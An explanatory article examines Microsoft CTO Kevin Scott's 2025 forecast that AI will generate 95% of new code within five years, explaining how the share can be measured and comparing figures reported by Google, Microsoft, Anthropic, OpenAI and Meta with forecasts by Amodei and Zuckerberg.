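# Kevin Scott's forecast that 95% of code will be AI-generated by 2030

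## What Kevin Scott predicted and what a 95% share means

In March 2025 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, predicted that AI would generate 95% of code within five years. Code is the set of instructions that make up a computer program, written in a language such as Python or C++. For most of the history of computing, people typed nearly all of it, with some help from tools that filled in standard passages. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can also write code, and by 2025 the heads of large software companies were reporting how much of their code came from these models. Scott's figure was about three times the share that Microsoft or Google reported that spring. He added that although AI would produce the code, that did not mean it would be doing the software engineering.

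According to Webex's *Systems & AI*, Scott held engineering posts at Google, the mobile advertising company AdMob and LinkedIn before he joined Microsoft. There he leads AI strategy, and he had a large part in the partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He still held the post in June 2026, when he gave the talk that is the subject of Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality*. He has a stake in the forecast because Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot, a coding tool built on language models, and can sell more of it as AI writes more code.

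### The exchange on 20VC

Scott made the forecast as a quick answer in a long interview with Harry Stebbings, a venture capitalist who hosts the podcast 20VC. The episode came out on 31 March 2025, and the running order in 20VC's *Microsoft CTO on Where Value Accrues in an AI World* (2025) lists a little over three minutes on the future of software development, from 28:34 to 31:53. The seven takeaways from the interview that 20VC (2025) sent its newsletter readers a few days later did not include the 95% figure.

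In a Chinese translation of the full episode, Roger's Note's *微軟首席技術官Kevin Scott談AI世界中價值的流向*, Stebbings asks Scott what percentage of brand-new code (全新的程式碼) AI, rather than humans, will be writing in five years' time. Scott's answer, in English, was "95% is going to be AI-generated." He added that people would write very little code line by line.

The meaning of the 95% figure depends heavily on whether Stebbings said "new", and the evidence that he did is the translation. Slashdot's *95% of Code Will Be AI-Generated Within Five Years, Microsoft CTO Says* (2025), like other English-language write-ups, gives Scott's answer without the question. The translation is rough in places. For example, when Stebbings asks which competitor Scott most respects, the speaker labels attribute the answer, "Google", to Stebbings himself. Still, a translator has little reason to add "brand-new" to a question,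 and a question about what AI will be writing in five years is most naturally about code that does not exist yet.

Scott immediately qualified the forecast. Slashdot quotes him as saying "It doesn't mean that the AI is doing the software engineering job" and, after a cut, "authorship is still going to be human." The cut makes his claim about authorship broader than it was, because in the translation he says that the more important and more interesting part will remain entirely with humans, which means AI could take over the duller parts. Slashdot also credits Scott with a line about programmers going from "input master" to "prompt master". The closest line in the translation is from Stebbings, who asks what authorship means once you are no longer the master of the input. Scott replies by comparing AI with earlier programming tools.

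A month later some reporters turned the forecast into one about Microsoft. On 29 April 2025 Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, said that AI had written perhaps 20 to 30% of the code in some of its projects, a figure that was easy to pair with Scott's. PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI generates fantastic Python code* reports that Scott expects "a whopping 95% of the company's code" to come from AI by 2030. Channel8's *Microsoft CEO* cites "company projections" for the same rise at Microsoft. The futurist Matthew Griffin (2025) named the company in his headline, *Microsoft CTO says 95% of the companys code will be AI generated*, but described a forecast about programming code in general, as did TechSpot's *Microsoft CTO predicts AI generate 95 percent code*. SiliconANGLE (2025) instead broadened the forecast to "more than 95% of all code". Neither Scott nor his interviewer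 mentions Microsoft's own code in the exchange, and Scott cites no company projection, so Microsoft's figures alone cannot test his forecast.

Five years from the episode's release is the end of March 2030. Scott describes R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a few weeks old. The two men therefore recorded the episode a little before its release, but that moves the deadline by weeks at most. "By 2030" in the headlines could mean the start or the end of that year. By early December 2026, twenty of the sixty months had passed.

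Scott gave a firm date, but he did not say whose code he meant, what unit to count it in or how to measure it, and Stebbings did not ask.

### What the fraction can mean

A share of code is a fraction:

AI share = AI-generated code ÷ all code in the same set

AI-generated code is program text that an AI model produced, whether or not a person then reviewed or edited it. To calculate its share of all code, the AI-generated code and the total must be measured in the same unit and cover the same owners, stage of work and dates. Changing any of these can change the share substantially, even if nobody works differently.

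The meaning of a 95% share depends most on when the counted code was written. The share of new code is the AI-generated part of the code added in a given period. The share of existing code is the AI-generated part of a whole codebase, meaning all the code behind a product or company, including old lines. Suppose a codebase starts with 100 million lines, all human-written, and gains 10 million lines a year, of which 95% are AI-generated. If nobody deletes anything, AI will have produced 9.5 million of 110 million lines (8.6%) after one year and 47.5 million of 150 million (31.7%) after five. Scott's forecast would have been correct for new code in each of those years, but more than 60 percentage points too high for existing code.

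The existing share keeps rising slowly after that. It passes one half in the twelfth year but never reaches 95%, because the original human lines stay in the count. The share would rise faster if the company also deleted 10 million of the old lines each year. The codebase would then stay at 100 million lines, and AI would account for 47.5% of it after five years. A start-up has no old code, so the AI shares of its new and existing code are the same from the first day. This helps explain how a figure of 95% could appear publicly before Scott's forecast. Eleven days before the episode, LeadDev's *95% AI-written code* (2025) reported Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as saying that about a quarter of its current companies had used AI to write 95% or more of their code.

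Executives have not consistently distinguished between existing code and new code. 80 Level's *30% of Microsoft's Code Has Been Written by AI* quotes Nadella as referring to code "inside of our repos today" (repositories, where a company stores its code), which sounds like existing code. The Express Tribune gives Google's figure of over 30% as a share of new code. SiliconANGLE still judged the companies to be about level, though it conceded that it was unclear how either figure was measured.

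The AI share of new code also depends on the period measured. If it rose linearly from 30% to 95% over five years, with the same amount of new code each year, it would be 95% at the end but 62.5% over the whole period. Scott was asked where things would stand in five years, so the share at the end is the fairer reading.

Code also goes through stages on its way into a product. A programmer or an AI system drafts some code and saves it as a commit, which is a recorded set of changes to a codebase and can be of any size. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into a shared codebase, usually open to review first. Code counts as merged only once it is in the shared codebase. Suppose an AI tool suggests 1,000 lines in a week. The programmer accepts 300 of them, later deletes 100 of those, types another 100 lines herself and merges the result. AI's share of the week's code could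 accurately be given as 91% of all the lines drafted, 75% of the lines she accepted or typed, or 67% of the lines merged.

The share is usually measured in lines of code, and Scott's remark about line-by-line writing suggests he meant lines. It can also be measured in functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), commits or pull requests. Suppose a team merges nine human-written fixes of ten lines each and one AI-generated feature of 1,710 lines, each as a separate pull request. The AI share is 95% by lines and 10% by pull requests.

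Counting lines also counts padding, as Slashdot readers pointed out on 2 April 2025. One, who found that language models write bloated code, asked whether Scott meant 95% of useful code or 95% of lines. Another described a custom function that used more than 20 lines to format a date when one line would have been enough. If a model writes the long version where a person would have written the short one, the AI share rises even though the program does nothing more.

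The share also depends on whose code is counted. An individual can already reach 95%. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, the programmer Simon Willison estimated in April 2026 that he had not typed about 95% of his code himself. A worldwide figure has to weight producers by how much code they write. If a start-up writes 100,000 lines a year, 95% of them AI-generated, and a bank writes 900,000, 20% of them AI-generated, the average of the two firms' shares is 57.5%, but AI generated only 27.5% of their combined code. A forecast about code in general concerns the combined share, and most of the code needed to calculate it is in private repositories, where outsiders can't count it.

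### The AI-to-human ratio

Percentages close to 100 are easier to judge as a ratio of AI-generated lines to human-written lines, which is the AI share divided by the human share. The baseline for the last two columns of the table is a team that used to write all its code by hand.

| AI share | AI-to-human ratio | Total output, if people write as many lines as before | Human lines, if total output stays the same |
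|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 times as much | down 50% |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 4 times as much | down 75% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 10 times as much | down 90% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 20 times as much | down 95% |

The step from 90% to 95% looks like a small one, and it more than doubles the ratio.

A 95% share doesn't show how much less code people are writing, or how many programmers have work, because total output can change too. If output rises twentyfold, programmers could be writing as many lines as they did before AI. If it rises fivefold, they would be writing a quarter as many, and if it stays flat, human lines would fall by 95%. The share can rise entirely because of extra code that no one would have bothered to write by hand.

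### Hard cases

Some lines are hard to classify as AI-generated or human-written. Suppose a model writes a line that adds 20% tax to a price, and a person corrects the rate to 25%. The line still counts as AI-generated because editing it doesn't change where it came from, even though the correct rate, the only thing in the line that someone had to know, came from the person. If the person instead deletes the line and types a different one, the new line is human-written. There is no natural boundary between a correction and a rewrite, so anyone measuring the AI-generated share has to choose one.

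Dictation reverses the problem, because the model produces text that the programmer has already decided on. Willison explains his 95% partly by saying that he can now tell a model to rename a variable or add a particular line in a particular place. Counting that text as AI-generated is right for a forecast about who writes the lines, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it as a measure of who did the thinking.

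With autocompletion, the programmer begins a line and a model offers the rest. Only the part the model supplied is AI-generated, so the line can be divided fairly by counting characters but not by counting lines. PC Gamer called Microsoft's 30% figure "fuzzy at best", partly because it may include autocompleted text. Internet of Bugs, a software newsletter, was more suspicious of the Y Combinator figure, and took it to mean that start-ups had written 95% of their code in an editor that used a language model for autocompletion. On that reading, a line would count even if a person had typed every character, and the percentage would mostly reflect which editor people used.

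Code written by a coding agent is easier to classify as AI-generated than autocompleted code. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps, whereas autocompletion only finishes a line as a person types. GitHub Copilot used to offer mainly autocompletion. By September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Інженер Microsoft заявив про кінець епохи ручного коду* (2026), it could take a task in plain language, study the repository, change several files, run the tests and prepare a pull request for a developer to review. If the developer approves the pull request unchanged, every line the agent added is AI-generated, whether one counts characters, lines or pull requests.

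Older tools without AI also generate code. Scott's example on the podcast was Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone apps, which generates standard code, called boilerplate, when a developer drags buttons and menus onto a screen. Boilerplate of this kind counts toward the total but not toward the AI share, since no AI model produced it. No human typed it either, but Stebbings offered Scott only two options, AI-generated or human-written. If a program has 60 AI-generated lines, 10 human-written lines and 30 lines of boilerplate from a tool like Xcode, the AI share is 60% of all the code, or 86% if the boilerplate is excluded. Likewise, a 95% AI share means 19 AI-generated lines for every human-written line only if every line is one or the other.

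AI's share also depends on whether deleted code counts. A coding agent hunting for a bug may write a short script to test an idea, run it once and delete it, so the script is AI-generated but never merged. If an agent writes 900 lines of such scripts in a day and adds 50 lines to the product, while a programmer adds 50 more by hand, AI has generated 95% of the code written that day and half of the code merged. Stebbings asked about new code, which includes the deleted scripts.

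## How much new code AI writes now

The highest published shares of AI-generated code come from companies describing their own work. Programmers surveyed about their own code give lower estimates, and measurements of public code are mostly lower still. These figures measure different things over different periods, so two that are far apart can both be right.

### Google and Microsoft

Google has several times disclosed how much of its new code is AI-generated, which makes it the easiest large company to follow. On a call with investors in October 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai put the share at more than a quarter, according to McKenna's *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (2024). By April 2025 he put it at over 30%, according to The Express Tribune. The share reached 50% that autumn and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code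 is AI-generated* (2026).

Pichai's wording barely changed over those eighteen months. In 2024 he described code "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers" (Al-Sibai, *Google CEO Says 25 Percent of Its Code Is Now AI-Generated*). In 2026 he described it as AI-generated and approved by engineers (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). So Google's figure covers new code that has passed human review, which probably excludes scripts that an agent runs once and deletes. The wording doesn't specify whether Google counts lines, characters or something else, or how it treats a line that an engineer has corrected.

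The way engineers produce this code has changed more than the wording of the figure. Pichai said in April 2026 that the company's way of working was now "truly agentic", with engineers supervising groups of agents instead of prompting a model for each piece. The quarter of new code reported as AI-generated in 2024 may therefore include a lot of autocompleted text, and the three quarters reported in 2026 much less. If so, the later figure is more reliable, because agents' code is easier to classify.

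Google also sells the Gemini models that its engineers use, so it benefits from reporting a high number, and nobody outside the company can audit the figure. Other companies have published high shares too, including 65% at Snap in April 2026, according to Semafor, and 90% for most teams at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to 404 Media. But a company where AI writes 15% of the code has little reason to announce it, so the average of the published figures is probably too high for companies in general.

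Microsoft has been much vaguer. Its only figure comes from a remark by Satya Nadella in April 2025, which reporters transcribed differently. In TechSpot's version, he says AI wrote "maybe 20 percent, 30 percent" of the code in the company's repositories, "and some of our projects" are probably all written by software. On that reading, the range covers Microsoft's repositories as a whole. PC Gamer has "in some of our projects" instead, which limits the range to certain projects and leaves no figure for the rest.

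Neither version makes clear whether Nadella meant new or existing code. He was more likely thinking of recent code, although his words suggest existing code. If a codebase grows each year by a tenth of its original size, AI would have to write every new line for two and a half years to account for 20% of the whole. In April 2025, AI's share of new code at Google had only just passed 30%.

He has not updated the figure. Second Talent, a recruitment company's blog, notes that Microsoft has published no new share since April 2025. In Microsoft (2026), the company did report that over 90% of its developers use GitHub Copilot and that AI review covers 90% of its pull requests. Neither figure is the share of code written by AI. For example, if 90% of developers had AI write a tenth of their lines and the rest used none, AI would have written 9% of the code, assuming all the developers produced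 the same amount.

Some articles have presented Microsoft's old 30% figure as new. Miami Herald's *Microsoft CEO sends a blunt message to IT workers*, about events in May 2026, says Nadella revealed it "earlier this year". 404 Media correctly dates it to 2025. The mistake makes Microsoft look stuck at 30% while Google went from about 30% to 75%, but there is no Microsoft figure for 2026 to compare.

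In DX's *How Microsoft sees engineering bottlenecks changing with AI*, Tim Bozarth, a Microsoft corporate vice president who works on how the company measures its engineers, complains that people have gone back to counting lines of code and pull requests, which he thought the industry had given up years ago. He objects that people change their behaviour to suit the measure, so programmers whose managers count lines will write a lot of poor code. Measuring the share of code written by AI has the same problem, because programmers can raise it by padding their work with AI-generated code.

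### What programmers estimate

Sonar, which sells software for checking code, polled 979 programmers for its State of Code Developer Survey. They estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, and they expected that share to reach 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027.

Averaging Sonar's 42% with Google's 75% would be a mistake. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* objects that Sonar's survey figure combines AI-assisted code with AI-generated code, which can make it much higher than the AI-generated share alone. Suppose a programmer merges 100 lines. A model wrote 30, she typed 12 after a model explained how, and she wrote the other 58 without help. She would report 42% to Sonar, but the AI-generated share is 30%.

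The two figures also cover different people and dates, so their average, 58.5%, would not describe any group of programmers at any time. Sonar's figure is for the whole of 2025, when Google's share rose from above 25% to 50%. Sonar's respondents were also guessing, since few programmers keep a count of which lines they typed.

The survey is more useful for showing how fast programmers expected AI's share of code to grow. They expected AI-influenced code to rise from 42% to 65% of the total in two years, which would multiply its ratio to other code by about 2.6, from 0.72 to 1.86. Google's ratio of AI to human code rose ninefold in eighteen months. Either Google is unusual or the programmers expected too little growth, and the forecasts alone aren't enough to tell which.

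Lenz prefers an estimate that AI writes 26.9% of production code, meaning code that runs in live products. It attributes this figure to the publication ShiftMag, which it says analysed 4.2 million developers between November 2025 and February 2026, and gives 22% for the previous quarter. A share of production code across that many developers would be close to the measure needed to test Scott's forecast. But the figure is second-hand and deserves less weight than the sample size suggests, because it depends on how someone decided which code was AI-generated.

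### Detecting AI code by its style

Outsiders can check public code, most of which is on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. But a line of Python looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it, so Daniotti (2026) and three colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to recognise the style of AI-generated functions.

To train the classifier, they needed examples of human and AI code. For human code, they took Python functions from 2018, before language models could write usable code. Programming styles change, so they added functions from 2022 and 2024 taken from HumanEval, a family of datasets for testing code-writing models. For AI code, they had one language model describe each human function in English, including its inputs and outputs. A second model then wrote a new function from the description alone, because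 a single model might have carried traces of the human version into its own. The two functions in each pair did nearly the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in style rather than differences in the tasks people and models work on.

Another model, GraphCodeBERT, then turned each function into a list of numbers based on its text, its comments and how data passes between its variables. The classifier used those numbers to learn to tell the two groups apart. It scored 0.96 for area under the ROC curve on functions it had not seen before. This means that, given a random AI-written function and a random human-written one, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

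Daniotti's team ran the classifier on 5 million functions from 31 million commits made between 2019 and 2024. The commits came from about 100,000 developers in the United States and 60,000 in five other countries. By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of the American developers' Python functions. The share was 23 to 24% in Germany and France, 20% in India, and lower in Russia and China. Americans who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, while the most experienced used it for 27%.

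The researchers also compared each American developer's work at different times. An increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. The gain came entirely from senior developers, whose commits rose 6.2%, while early-career developers showed no significant effect. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, put the American share at 30.1% and the gain at 2.4%, and those numbers still circulate.

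The small gain of 3.6% suggests that in 2024 AI was mostly writing code that people would otherwise have typed. If the 29% had all been extra, output would have risen by about 41%, because 29 AI functions would have been added to every 71 human ones. The evidence is loose, since commits can be of any size and the researchers think errors in the classifier make their estimate too low.

The study's 29% is close to Google's "more than a quarter" from the same autumn. This is some evidence that company figures were not wildly inflated at the time, although the study counted functions in open-source Python and Google did not say what unit it used for its own code. The study's main weakness now is its age, since its data end in December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. Its classifier was also somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from people's real conversations with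 AI.

### Counting agent marks

Coding agents are often easier to detect than autocompletion because many of them leave agent marks, which are public traces of their contribution, such as a co-author line on a commit. Two groups have published shares based on these marks. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers only Anthropic's Claude Code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) covers 22 agents.

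| Source | Date | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Laughlin and colleagues | February 2026 | Commits by Claude Code | All public commits on GitHub | 4% |
| Amplifying | October 2026 | Pull requests with any agent's mark | Public pull requests in 32 programming languages | 30.1% |
| Amplifying | Late November 2026 | Pull requests with any agent's mark | The 1,990 most recent public pull requests, sampled in two batches | 17.8% |

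The table's three rows have different denominators, so they don't reliably show that agents' share rose steeply and then fell in the autumn. The October figure leaves out pull requests outside the 32 languages. The November sample takes whatever was newest on GitHub, and 7.4% of that came from dependency bots, simple programs that keep a project's borrowed code up to date. Removing the bots would raise the November share only to about 19%, so most of the gap must come from the choice of languages, the dates or the way Amplifying searched. The share varies by language, from 16.3% for Vue, used for web pages, to 42.6% for Swift, used mainly for iPhone apps.

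AI's share of the same work can also differ greatly depending on whether commits or pull requests are counted. If nine people each open a pull request containing one commit, and an agent opens one containing eleven, the agent has made 10% of the pull requests and 55% of the commits.

This makes it hard to judge the forecast O'Laughlin and colleagues made alongside their 4% figure, that Claude Code would be making more than 20% of all daily public commits by the end of 2026. With a month to go, all the agents together had marked 17.8% of the sampled pull requests, so Claude Code's share of those was below 20%. Its share of commits could still have been above 20% if it splits its work into more commits than people do.

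A count of marks misses a lot of AI-generated code. Autocompleted code and code copied from a chatbot have no mark. Agents that work inside a code editor often save their changes under the programmer's name. Even a signed commit can lose its signature when a project squashes several commits into one before merging. Private repositories can't be counted at all. Amplifying therefore describes its counts as floors, meaning that the true number of pull requests involving an agent is at least that high.

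A mark shows that an agent took part in a pull request, not how much of the code it wrote, so the share of pull requests that are marked can be higher or lower than the share of lines written by AI. For example, suppose 18 of 100 equally long pull requests are marked, or 18%. If agents wrote half the lines in those 18 and AI wrote nothing in the other 82, AI wrote 9% of all the lines. If autocompletion and chatbots instead wrote 30% of the lines in those 82, AI wrote about 34%.

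In February 2026, about 22 to 29% of GitHub projects showed some use of coding agents, while Claude Code made 4% of commits. The share of projects is an even less direct measure of how much code AI writes than the share of commits, because a project counts whether an agent wrote one of its commits or all of them.

### When Google would reach 95%

Of these series, only Google's has enough points from one source to extend towards 95%, and the result is more an illustration than a forecast. Extending the percentages in a straight line doesn't work, because Google's share rose by 25 points in the six months to April 2026, and another 25 points by October would have left no human-written code. Extending the ratio of AI-written to human-written code avoids this problem, because the ratio can grow indefinitely while the share stays below 100%.

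| Date | AI share of Google's new code | AI-to-human ratio |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 25% | 0.33 |
| April 2025 | 30% | 0.43 |
| Autumn 2025 | 50% | 1 |
| April 2026 | 75% | 3 |
| Scott's forecast | 95% | 19 |

The ratio tripled in about twelve months, between October 2024 and autumn 2025, and tripled again in about six. To get from 3 to 19, it has to grow by a factor of 6.3, or a little under 1.7 triplings. Counting from April 2026, Google would reach 95% in about ten months (February 2027) if each tripling takes six months, or about twenty months (December 2027) if each takes twelve. Both dates are more than two years before Scott's deadline of March 2030.

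The faster dates assume that the recent pace will last, and two intervals are too few to show that it will. Between October 2024 and April 2025 the ratio grew by less than a third, and at that pace Google would not reach 95% until about December 2029. That date also depends on rounding, since Pichai said "more than a quarter" and "over 30%". If the true shares were 27% and 31%, the same calculation gives January 2031, after the deadline.

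There are also practical reasons why it might not. To reach 95% while Google's engineers kept writing as many lines as in April 2026, AI would have to write 6.3 times as much, and Google's total output of new code would be five times as large. If output stayed flat, human lines would have to fall by 80%. Faster growth in output would mean more code to review, since Google says all the AI-generated code is reviewed. Bozarth describes the same difficulty at Microsoft, where AI has already increased the number of changes that people have to evaluate. Whether human lines fall depends on what kind of code makes up the quarter that people still write. If engineers just haven't got round to delegating it, it could disappear quickly, but if it is code that the models get wrong, progress will depend on better models.

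Google is one company, and it has its own models and a strong incentive to use them. If AI wrote 95% of Google's new code in 2027 and 50% of everyone else's, and Google produced 1% of the world's new code, AI's share worldwide would be 50.45%. That is less than half a percentage point higher than if Google were also at 50%.

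## Amodei's and Zuckerberg's forecasts and how they turned out

Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg each made two forecasts similar to Scott's in the same spring. The deadlines for those forecasts have now passed.

| Speaker | Date in 2025 | Quantity | AI's share | Horizon | Deadline | How sure he sounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10 March | "The code", with no owner named | 90% | 3 to 6 months | June to September 2025 | Fairly sure ("I think we'll be there") |
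| Amodei | 10 March | The same | "Essentially all" | 12 months | March 2026 | Unsure ("we may be") |
| Scott | 31 March | Brand-new code | 95% | 5 years | March 2030 | Sure ("is going to be") |
| Zuckerberg | 29 April | Development of Meta's Llama models | "Maybe half" | About a year | April 2026 | Very unsure ("probably, I don't know") |
| Zuckerberg | Same week | Code for the Llama work | Most | 12 to 18 months | April to October 2026 | A guess |

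Scott's forecast covers a period ten to twenty times as long as Amodei's first one. It also predicts a higher share of AI-generated code, 95% against Amodei's 90%, which means a ratio of AI-generated to human-written code of 19 to 1 rather than 9 to 1. If both forecasts were right, AI would have reached 90% by September 2025 and then taken another four and a half years to reach 95%.

### What Amodei said

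At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, its president, Mike Froman, asked Amodei whether AI would let people do more or leave them idle on a basic income. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei uses programming as his example because AI is progressing fastest there. He thinks that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code".

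Amodei doesn't say whose code he means. He introduces the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests he was generalising from Anthropic's own experience. But the question was about everyone's jobs, and he talks about a "world" where AI writes the code, so most listeners would have taken him to mean the whole software industry. That reading is more natural, and it makes the forecast harder to meet.

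Amodei's twelve-month forecast is weaker than people often make it sound, because he said only that we "may" be in a world where AI writes essentially all of the code. He gave no probability for either coding forecast, although earlier in the talk he said he was 70 or 80% confident that AI models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years.

Amodei also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He agreed with Scott on this for the near term, but he expects AI to eventually take over those tasks too.

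### The industry missed the date

In September 2025, reporters at The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, how the forecast had held up. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. These percentages deserve little weight because they are a chatbot's summary of industry surveys. The column also quotes Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the start-up Julius AI. He said he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see, but he thought the share was much lower for the code running behind it.

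Google's figures are better evidence. AI was writing half of the company's new code that autumn, while Amodei had forecast 90% for the industry. The rest of the industry was very unlikely to be far enough ahead of Google to bring the average up to 90%. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard by AI Forecast Ledger, also lists Amodei's forecast as missed.

The industry didn't reach "essentially all" by March 2026 either. Even Google was only at 75% a month later. This second miss counts for less against Amodei because he said only that it "may" happen. If he privately put the chance at 30%, he would have expected such a forecast to miss seven times out of ten. But that wording also means no outcome could have proved it wrong.

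### Anthropic got there late

Amodei has defended the 90% forecast as true of his own company. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and that people thought he had been wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. He was right that a 90% share doesn't imply firing anyone, but 70% would still fall well short of the forecast, since AI would be writing about 2.3 times as much code as humans instead of 9 times as much. A few weeks later he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

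Both remarks appear in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, published a little over seven months after the forecast. Redwood read the forecast charitably, as applying only to Anthropic, and still concluded that it had probably failed. It estimated that AI had written about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged, and that a minority of teams had reached 90%. If one also counted every script that was at all useful, including those run only once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood made these estimates as an outsider, using public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees.

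The two estimates are compatible if Claude was writing a lot of scripts. Suppose Anthropic merged 100 lines of code, 50 of them by Claude, and people wrote no scripts by hand. Claude would have had to write another 400 lines of scripts for AI's share of all useful code to reach 90%. It would have needed only about 67 for that share to pass 70%, halfway between 50% and 90%.

Redwood left the scripts out because most people who ask how much code an engineer writes are thinking of code that stays in use. It also left out the code that models write while Anthropic trains them. Models in training write so many practice programs that counting them could put AI's share near 100% even at a company whose engineers wrote all of its product code by hand.

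By January 2026, people at Anthropic were making larger claims. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI had written all of his own code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. He had submitted 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson put the figure at 70 to 90% company-wide and about 90% for Claude Code. The spokesperson's range is the better estimate for the whole company because Cherny runs the team most likely to write its code with AI.

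That same week, Fortune (2026) called the 90% forecast "largely true" of Anthropic but misstated its horizon as six to nine months, when Amodei had said three to six. The longer horizon would have moved the deadline to December 2025, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it was.

Redwood had asked Anthropic to publish an official number and explain its method, which the company did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. A footnote confirms Redwood's distinction, explaining that the estimate of 90% or more by Anthropic's leaders included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production.

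Claude probably wrote more than the 80% of merged code that Anthropic credits to it, because Anthropic's method misses some of its lines. Older tools also generated some of the remaining code. If Claude is credited with exactly 80 of every 100 merged lines, and about half of the other 20 were its uncredited work or the output of older tools, then the AI-generated share was already about 90%. So Anthropic may have reached that level by May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast and eight months after its deadline. Redwood had expected it to take nine to fifteen months.

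Later reports don't settle when it happened. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes the AI-written share of merged code only as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In October, when Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share offering, the French trade publication LeMagIT ran the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), or "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude". "Claude's code" could be narrower than all of Anthropic's code, and Claude Code had already reached 90% by January.

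For Anthropic, Amodei was wrong about the date but roughly right about where the share was heading. A manager who stopped hiring programmers in March 2025, expecting AI to write nearly all code by September, would have made a bad mistake. Someone who used the forecast only to judge whether AI could write most of a serious software company's code within two years would have been right, even though Anthropic's own share had been in the low single digits a few weeks earlier. For the industry as a whole, the forecast has not come true, so calling it late is too generous.

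### What the share meant for Anthropic's engineers

A share of 80% or more didn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's engineers were writing less code themselves. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times the engineer's daily total in 2024. Some of the remainder is uncredited or tool-generated code, so the human part is smaller. If people wrote 5% of the lines, each engineer's handwritten code was 0.4 times the 2024 daily total.

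The company warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood had guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has very little value. The August risk report is consistent with that guess. In it, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

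### OpenAI

OpenAI has published less about how it counts AI-written code. At its developer conference in autumn 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said that almost all of the company's new code "is written by Codex users", according to the news item *Sam Altman* (2025). Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. The remark would be true even if every engineer used Codex for a tenth of their code and typed the rest, so it doesn't show how much of the code Codex writes.

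In spring 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put AI's share of the company's code at about 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). He added that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing, so the 80% sounds more like an impression than a measurement. Drecksler's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20% to 80% of code in December* adds that a human remains responsible for all the code OpenAI merges. A jump from 20% to 80% would raise the ratio of AI-generated to human-written code sixteenfold in a month, whereas Google's ratio took eighteen months to rise ninefold. Engineers could conceivably have switched to agents that quickly, but the round numbers suggest that Brockman was giving his impression of the change in December.

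By the middle of 2026, the two companies that make the best-known coding agents were both reporting about 80%, slightly more than Google. That was far more than most people had expected, but still below the forecasts of 90% and "essentially all".

### Zuckerberg and Meta

Zuckerberg made his first forecast on stage with Satya Nadella at LlamaCon, Meta's event for developers who use its Llama language models. He had just asked Nadella how much of Microsoft's code AI was writing, and admitted he had no comparable number for Meta. According to GeekWire (2025), he then said Meta was betting that AI would do "maybe half the development" of Llama within the next year, and a growing share after that.

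Zuckerberg's "half" could be harder to reach than Amodei's 90%, or even his "essentially all", because Zuckerberg was forecasting development, which covers more than code. Suppose an engineer working on Llama used to spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and the other 28 choosing experiments, studying the results and reviewing colleagues' work. If AI took over all the coding and nothing else, it would produce 100% of the code but do 30% of the development, measured by the hours the work used to take. To reach half, it would also have to take over 8 of the other 28 hours. Zuckerberg's forecast is also harder to check, because development has no obvious unit, and measuring it in hours, tasks or experiments would give different answers.

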